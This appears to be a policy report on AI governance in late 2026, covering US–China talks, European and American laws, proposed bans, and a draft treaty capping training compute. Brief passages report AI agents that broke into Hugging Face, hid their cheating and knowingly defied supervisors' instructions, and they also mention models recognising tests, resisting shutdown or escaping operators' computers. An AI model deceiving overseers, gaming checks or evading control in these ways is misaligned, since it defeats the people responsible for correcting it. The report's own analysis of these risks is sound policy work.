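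In the same speech he described a new Board of Trade that would identify $30 billion of goods in each direction for lower tariffs, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The AI talks are therefore part of a wider bargain, which gives both governments a reason to continue them but also means that a dispute over soybeans or chips could interrupt them.

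Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. It is also unclear how serious an incident must be before a government has to report it. A government can only pass on what it knows, so the channel will work no better than the rules requiring companies to report incidents to their own authorities. Companies may hesitate to admit a failure if they expect a rival power to hear of it within hours.

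After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. An extension to other weapons is plausible because the two countries agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the public has only the American side's spoken account of it.

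Even that account contains more than one rule. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent also described the agreement as a promise that no major operation should start without a human being involved. Suppose a general orders an attack and drones then choose their own targets. That would keep the promise about starting operations but break the rule that humans take part in every military decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A human would still be involved, but might only approve what the machine recommended.

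The understanding would restrict how armed forces use AI, if both sides kept to it. It would still allow both sides to develop more capable systems, and Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition.

### Why analysts do not call this arms control

War on the Rocks classes the US–China arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid misreading each other. It does so because the arrangements don't limit either country's weapons, as an arms control treaty would, or give each side a way to check on the other, as such a treaty usually does.

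The standard example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It gave leaders a quick way to explain themselves during later crises, including the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, though it removed no missiles. If an AI agent from an American laboratory attacked a Chinese power company, a similar channel could let Washington tell Beijing that the attack was an accident before Beijing decided it was an act of war. According to War on the Rocks, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran.

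Confidence-building measures are easier to agree on because neither country has to give up a model or admit an inspector. For the same reason, either can abandon them at any time. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under one such agreement, the Vienna Document. Officials can also start to treat talks as the goal and count each meeting as progress.

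AI is harder to control by treaty than missiles. The same model can write hospital software and plan a cyberattack, so a government cannot ban the dangerous version and keep the useful one. Cheating is hard to detect, and neither the United States nor China wants to reveal what its best systems can do. Nobody knows how large a military advantage AI will bring, and a government that expects a decisive one will hesitate to give it up. Great powers have also lost interest in arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

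These obstacles explain why the two governments began with a hotline, but a hotline may not lead to anything stronger. The exchange on testing has more potential, because two governments that measured dangerous abilities in the same way could at least agree on when a model had passed a given danger threshold.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its leaders to sign a Manchester Compact on AI safety at their summit on 27 and 28 November that year. He told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that the world was near a tipping point, partly because recursive self-improvement had come much closer in recent months. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he is seeking agreement on four principles:

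- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third principles would put roughly what American companies have promised in the White House Accord into an international agreement. The first could go much further. The UN's scientific panel found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, so the first principle, if read strictly, would stop companies from building such systems until those methods exist. Burnham does not appear to intend this. Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the plan aims for international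 agreement on how much risk is acceptable while companies build and run AI, rather than a halt to development. An agreed level of risk would still limit development if governments stopped companies that exceeded it, but the four principles leave for later the decision on whether governments would do so.

Burnham has promised that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, will publish details of proposed international technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The standards could matter more than the wording of the Compact, because "people can step in" means little until someone specifies how fast an operator must be able to shut down a model and how a tester would check. Britain is unusually well placed to write these standards because the institute's American counterpart has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according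 to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

His plan for reaching agreement is modeled on the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. He told the General Assembly in September that the G20 had used small working groups to write principles for each country to carry out, as ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports. But the major economies were all losing money in 2008 and wanted the same thing, whereas the country that is ahead in AI believes it is winning.

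In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, from the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use its presidency to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, but needs the support of the United States and China. The British government has also spoken of a regulatory coalition of the willing, according to The National. A coalition could start sooner and share testing methods among its members. But without the United States and China, where most frontier training happens, it could do little to slow that training unless its members restricted access to their markets.

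### The Paris Call for AI Security

President Emmanuel Macron of France has got further than Burnham because companies and governments have already signed his text. On 9 November he gathered about fifty participants, some by video. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part, along with Bessent and executives from seven companies, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed. Bessent's presence shows that Washington was willing to listen, but it does not mean that the United States signed.

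The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models. Testers would check whether models can help with cyberattacks or with nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons, and would look for signs that people could lose control of a system. Non-sensitive results would go into a public repository in a standard format, whereas disclosure today is selective.

Developers also promise to disclose known risks, give qualified independent evaluators access and build ways to interrupt their models. Governments promise to strengthen early warning of serious incidents, set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders. Liability could slow development indirectly, since a company that must pay for a disaster has a reason to test for longer. But governments have promised only to clarify the law,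 which they could do in the companies' favour.

The French presidency's announcement includes no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Signatories do not all want the same rules. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi of Japan supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. A company that tests a model, publishes the results and releases it anyway could keep most of its promises under the Call.

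### The G20 summit in Miami

Burnham will present his ideas to a sceptical host. The G20 leaders meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump National Doral, a resort the president's family owns, as WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) reports. The United States has narrowed the agenda to its economic priorities and has not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026). AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump says Xi will attend, which would be their fourth meeting of the year.

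The leaders already have an American text on AI to adopt. In September all G20 members, including China, Britain and France, endorsed the Carolina Principles at a ministerial meeting in North Carolina. These non-binding guidelines ask governments to regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it, and consider what is lost by delaying new products. Business Standard called the unanimous support a win for the Trump administration and Silicon Valley.

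Governments that speak of urgent danger at the UN have also endorsed a document that warns against delay, which weakens the common picture of a reluctant America facing a world that wants strict rules. They may have seen it as harmless, since it binds nobody, or as a small concession to keep good relations with Washington. Burnham can argue that technical standards and independent testing don't require a new regulator. A cap would be much harder to reconcile with the principles, because its purpose would be delay and somebody would have to license and inspect the largest training runs.

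### Who accepts what

The positions below are those of early December 2026. None of the entries is a binding international duty.

| Government | Shared testing | Incident reporting | Independent checks | Cap | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Expects to exchange methods with China | Yes, through a channel with China | Voluntary audits under the White House Accord | Opposed | Opposed |
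| China | Expected to exchange methods with the US, according to Bessent | Yes, through the same channel | Not part of the announced US–China arrangements | Not part of its announced proposals | Not part of its announced proposals |
| United Kingdom | Yes, with standards from its AI Security Institute | Yes, under the proposed Manchester Compact | Yes, under the proposed Compact | Not proposed | Not proposed |
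| France | Yes, under the Paris Call | Yes, under the Paris Call | Yes, under the Paris Call | Not in the Call | Not in the Call |
| Other governments that signed the Paris Call | Yes, though Japan's leader wants room for different approaches | Yes | Yes | Not in the Call | Not in the Call |

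## What do national laws and bills restrict?

The binding rules on frontier AI come from the European Union and individual American states, and they restrict development very little. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to assess dangers, publish or submit documents, and report serious incidents. Neither law limits the size of a model or makes companies get permission before training one. The proposals that would go further are still bills in the US Congress or essays by company executives.

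### The EU AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Most of it concerns uses such as medical devices and hiring, but one chapter covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. If training such a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations in total, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", roughly a danger large enough to affect health, safety or society across the Union.

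The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission may hear about a large training run before it finishes. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size. The Commission can also add a smaller model to the list based on other evidence, such as how many businesses use it.

Developers of these models must also test them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a developer that finds a danger must reduce it but doesn't necessarily have to abandon the model.

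Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to fix any problems it finds. Its strongest power is to make a developer restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's power under the EU AI Act depends on access to the European market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, so the Commission could keep an American model out of Europe but could not stop the company from training it or using it internally. The Act influences development through commercial pressure, since a company that expects to lose its European customers has a reason to build something safer.

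The threshold is also becoming outdated. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Developers can now train more capable models with the same number of operations, so a model below the threshold can do things that once required a much larger one. The Commission can change the threshold, but it would have to do so repeatedly.

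### State laws in the US

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These larger companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The companies must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. It must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects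 employees who report serious dangers.

SB 53 is weak because each company writes its own framework. California can punish a company for breaking its promises or lying about them, but not for promising too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, and so has one document for the law and another "for real". The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's heavier duties.

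Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature first passed would also have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law close to California's. Illinois has its own frontier-safety measure, SB 315.

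These laws will give California and New York officials more information about dangerous models, but neither law lets them order a company to stop training if its report alarms them.

### The order against Anthropic's models

The Trump administration restricted two frontier models directly in June 2026, without any new law. According to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter on 12 June. The department uses such letters to tell one company that a particular export needs a licence, without issuing a general rule. Anthropic then needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees.

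Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, Americans included, to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers to consider whether they need controls for checking nationality, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

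The directive's legal basis was doubtful. Export controls cover transfers of sensitive technology, and under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But a customer who asks a model a question never receives its parameters. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the directive an unprecedented use of these laws to target mere use of a model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the government had not published the order, which made its reasoning hard for outsiders to examine. Commerce ended the directive on 30 June, 18 days after it began (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), before any court had to settle whether it was legal.

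The order did not forbid training, but unlike SB 53 it restricted who inside the company could use the model, because it covered foreign employees. Frontier laboratories hire worldwide, and a laboratory whose foreign researchers need a licence to use its best model will build the next one more slowly. In the same month Trump signed an executive order on sharing models with the government before release, but ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes that process as voluntary. No law required a company to show officials a model before release, even though they could cut one off within hours by secret letter.

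### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September would ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence in the United States. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system would be illegal if it either outperformed people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

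The first test is stricter than the one in Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, which a system could meet just by matching people across many tasks. The press release for the introduced bill, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, describes only AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains".

The ban would be permanent, and the temporary pause on advanced AI (10²⁵ operations or more) would start at once. Stan reports that the pause has no set end date and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Because the president nominates a department's leaders, a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving minimal rules.

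After the pause, any company building advanced AI would need a federal charter, in effect a licence to operate. It would also have to give regulators full access to its systems, staff and facilities, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would submit plans to the department before development and need its final approval before public release. The department would in effect license individual training runs if it could reject a plan, but Roll Call mentions approval only for release.

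The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting a shutdown command. Removal may be hard, because researchers often find that a model trained to refuse a dangerous request still has the underlying ability, and that further training can bring it back.

People who tried to break or evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to Scripps News, they could lose their charters and have to hand their technology to the government for destruction.

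The bill would commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls. The domestic pause would not depend on these efforts. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

Some people who build the technology support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. He said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", the Los Angeles Times reported. The Alliance for Secure AI, which also campaigns on AI's dangers, praised the bill's sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

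Sanders had already tried to slow the industry with the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards against AI. Companies could still train models in existing data centres, so the effect on development would grow only gradually.

### Could the definition be applied to a real model?

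Whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "exceeds human performance" depends on which humans the law uses for comparison. Astra can finish some tasks that take a person a working week, and it is probably better than an average adult at programming, mathematics, translation and recalling medical facts. It would do worse than the best specialists in many fields, especially those that depend on judgment.

Someone would also have to list the domains to define "most" of them. A model would do far better on a list of school and university subjects than on a list of occupations, since many jobs require managing people or making decisions with little information. The department could settle this in its rules, but they would need to be precise, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids.

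The other part of the definition is harder to test because nobody can safely let a model try to disempower humanity. Officials would have to infer the ability from smaller experiments, and the UN's scientific panel has warned that some models recognise when they are being tested. A developer may also discover what a model can do only after training it. According to the sponsors' summary, the penalties would fall on anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban, so that developer could argue that it never attempted to do either.

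Another provision might apply to existing models much sooner. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. Read literally, a ban on systems that can deceive people would cover those agents.

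Stan, however, describes self-modification as a warning sign the department should watch for, which would be a much milder rule. Casar has said, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," so the sponsors apparently intend a narrower rule than a literal reading suggests. A company planning its next model would need to know which reading applied.

Only the threshold of 10²⁵ operations is clear enough for a developer to apply today. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 already exceeded it in 2023, so the pause would stop work on new models at a scale the industry reached three years ago. The bill's immediate effect would come from this pause, however the courts interpreted "superintelligence".

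### Narrower bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would require independent audits of AI companies and let the government step in when a model poses catastrophic risk, according to Scripps News. Trahan stresses that it would not rely on voluntary commitments. The bill would let training continue by default and require officials to prove that a particular model was dangerous, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill would make companies show that they had met the rules first. How much the FRONTIER Act limited development would depend on whether the government could halt a training run or only block a release.

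Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed the July break-in. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models, but it would not limit the size of the models they train. Shutting down a model would help if operators noticed trouble in time and the model ran only on computers they controlled, but it would not stop a copy that had escaped to someone else's computers.

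A bill's wording determines whether it covers a model's use inside the company that built it. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill on evaluating advanced AI defines "deploy" as providing access "outside the custody of the developer", which excludes internal use.

### Amodei's principles for a law

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks a law should cover that internal work. In the first *We Must Pace the Frontier* essay, published in September, he warned that within six to twelve months capable misaligned agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Slowing down enough to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety research could greatly reduce the risk, he argued. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

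- Outside evaluators work inside each company with the access of an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with China.

He admitted that some useful coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and would need government support. The obstacle is probably competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

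On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which names five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

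Under Amodei's plan, companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally and when they release it. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. This power would be much stronger than any in SB 53 or the EU's AI Act. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

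The most original part is the speed limit, which would require a company that finished a model much more capable than the last to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier model. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. At the rate METR has measured, the length of task that the best models can complete grows by about half in 60 days and by about three-quarters in 90. The delay would be substantial if the new model would otherwise have done much of the research. But the company could keep using its previous model, so AI-assisted development would slow but continue.

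The effect depends heavily on how "much more capable" is defined. If the threshold were high, a company could release a series of smaller improvements and never have to wait. Safety work is also hard to separate from other research, since a method for making a model follow instructions usually makes it a better product too.

For the last principle, Amodei would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain levels of capability unless safety has improved to match. He prefers this to a ceiling on computing power. It avoids the main fault of a fixed figure such as 10²⁵ operations, which becomes a poorer guide to a model's abilities each year. However, officials would have to predict capability or measure it partway through training. Amodei leaves the values of the thresholds to an agency such as CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre.

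In thezvi's view, the plan needs "teeth" because a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. Evaluators already working inside laboratories have not received full employee-like access, partly because companies have trade secrets to protect. Casar's more basic objection, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), was "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." He then called again for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

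### OpenAI's limit relative to people

On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, meaning one with exactly the goals that people intended, if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

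This resembles Amodei's last principle, but it is a call for shared standards among developers rather than a proposed law. It includes no threshold and no enforcer. Altman called it "a high-level idea" in an accompanying post, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

OpenAI does suggest a yardstick, called perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Testers take a text that the model has not seen and average the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

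L = −(1/N) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, and L is the log-perplexity. A lower L means better predictions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and recent models have scored below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and more than 44% for recent models.

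Pachocki links these seemingly small gains to large changes in what the models could do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps, and models scoring below 0.8 have shown transformative skill in cybersecurity and mathematics. He expects AI to help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027. If those advances let developers reach the same score with far less computing power, a limit based on perplexity would still work, but a compute threshold would miss the resulting models.

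Pachocki himself lists several problems with the measure, according to Mint's *Explained*. The most serious is that perplexity does not reflect progress made after pre-training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, points out that OpenAI's own chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all the progress between those two models.

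Companies also divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. Their scores are therefore not directly comparable, as Microsoft's AI chief has said, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. No one knows the lowest possible score, since some of any text is unpredictable. Pachocki expects smaller gains to produce larger leaps in ability as models approach that minimum, which would make it risky to set a limit close to it.

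The phrase "relative to people" is also hard to apply. Even small language models are better than people at guessing the next token, so perplexity can't be used to set a limit based on human performance. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and those would have to compare models with people.

OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can monitor what a model is doing. Pachocki gives a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, as an example of a suitable milestone. His essay does not specify the exact milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report relayed by International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

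### After the November elections

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 did not remove the main obstacle to a federal ban, which is President Trump's veto. He is in office until January 2029, and Congress can override him only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs.

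The FRONTIER Act is more likely to become law than a ban. It has a Republican sponsor, and it would require the kind of outside scrutiny that Trump has already accepted as a voluntary measure. He would find Amodei's principles harder to accept because they would let regulators stop a training run. Without Trump's support, a ban or a pause could become law only if many Republicans voted against him.

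## How would an international cap on AI training work, and could it be checked?

Under an international cap, governments would agree by treaty to forbid training runs above a set size and to let others check that they comply. With inspectors on site, governments could probably check a cap on very large runs using methods that mostly exist today, but a low cap would be much harder to check. Any fixed cap also gets weaker each year, because developers learn to do more with the same computing power.

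The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full treaty text with commentary. It was written by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the treaty.

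### The cap in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need permission and would train under supervision. Below 10²², anyone could train freely. Existing models could stay in use, but developers could train them further by no more than 10²³ operations. The 10²⁴ limit is about a twentieth of the estimated number of operations used to train GPT-4, so it would stop the leading laboratories' next models.

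The authors chose such a low figure because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model, and because they expect better methods to yield more capable models from the same number of operations.

A developer training a model in the supervised range would have to open its code and data to review and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing. A technical body could allow larger runs for purposes it judged safe, such as medical software or self-driving cars. Without such an exemption, a European company training a mid-sized translation model would need consent from both Washington and Beijing, which other governments may find hard to accept.

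The United States and China would also form the Executive Council that runs the treaty, though the Council could admit other members later. It would act only by consensus, so each of the two countries would have a veto.

Much like the Sanders–Casar bill, the draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It treats any unauthorised training run above the compute limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to test whether a model has that ability.

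### Registering and gathering the chips

Inspectors can check a limit on operations only if they know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues propose giving each government 120 days to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), enter it in an international register and move it to a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners would keep their chips, large data centres could stay where they are, and companies could keep running existing models for customers.

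The 16-chip limit follows from the training thresholds. Under favourable conditions, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a cluster just under the limit could therefore reach the supervised range unnoticed, but would need years to break the cap.

The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic even by the draft's own estimates. In the appendix, the authors expect authorities to register clusters of 10,000 chips or more on the first day and clusters of 100 by day 100, but clusters near the 16-chip limit only in the second year. They also think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and the people holding those chips have little reason to declare them.

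Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Members could sell AI chips to each other but normally not to countries outside the treaty, which would give those countries a reason to join. The Council could also limit yearly chip production so that no country could stockpile chips, leave the treaty and race ahead.

### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on faster AI chips and on training across scattered sites. Governments would have to forbid funding, publishing or teaching prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

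The limits on research are the most intrusive part of the draft, and the authors write that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They include the limits because better training methods can replace extra chips. If researchers kept improving those methods, training a dangerous model would eventually take so little computing power that inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which the authors consider morally wrong and perhaps impossible.

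To check the ban, governments would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. This is conceivable because the core group is small. The authors estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. A few people with ordinary computers could break the ban without satellites detecting it. In the United States, the ban would also face a free-speech challenge. American courts have never settled whether the government may restrict even nuclear-weapons information that private citizens work out independently.

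Recent progress has made this part of the draft harder to carry out. According to the draft, the AI systems of August 2025 could not do much to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on new training and largely ignore how existing models were used. If METR is right that AI now drives most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, a treaty signed today would also have to control what existing models are used for. The draft says this would probably require more invasive monitoring, and warns that it might become impossible if AI advanced far enough before governments acted.

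### Inspections, violations and lifting the cap

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors, cameras and meters would continuously monitor declared sites. Any member could also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected undeclared site. The host government would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's approval. No country would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

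However, the Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and the inspected country must accept the inspectors. As written, China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council vote to stop it. A veto would look suspicious, and each country would still have its own intelligence services. But this treaty depends on the two countries checking each other, so letting either refuse an inspection is a serious flaw.

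A member that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, and the other would have five days to give one. If the Council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage AI projects with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres. The attacking country would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended. The other members would promise in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

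The United States and China could organise all this against a smaller country. But the Council could not condemn either of them without its consent, so if one broke the treaty, the other would have to rely on what it dared to do alone. A member could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its AI clusters, and the others could still attack if it then worked towards superintelligence.

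The treaty has no end date. In their commentary, the authors suggest several conditions for lifting the cap:

- Alignment researchers have built up a record of success over several years.
- Experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence.
- Governments have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- An internationally monitored project is ready to proceed cautiously.

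Meeting these conditions could take decades. The treaty's articles do not include them. Both Council members would have to agree to lift the cap, so either could keep it in place indefinitely.

### Two milder designs

A licensing treaty would allow training runs of any size, but companies would need government approval for those above, say, 10²⁶ operations. Governments would refuse approval when a company could not show adequate safeguards. Few companies train at that scale, so the treaty would not affect most developers. But reviewers would have to judge a model before it was trained, and governments would be tempted to approve their own companies' runs. A licence would therefore reassure a rival government only if that government could see the evidence behind it.

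Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a treaty that would restrict AI development only if agreed warning signs appeared and safeguards had fallen behind. Developers would then have to slow or pause specified kinds of work. The two countries would choose the signs in advance, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or attempts by models to manipulate their own tests. Wagman, who once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, thinks Washington and Beijing don't need shared values, only agreement on which outcomes would be catastrophic for both.

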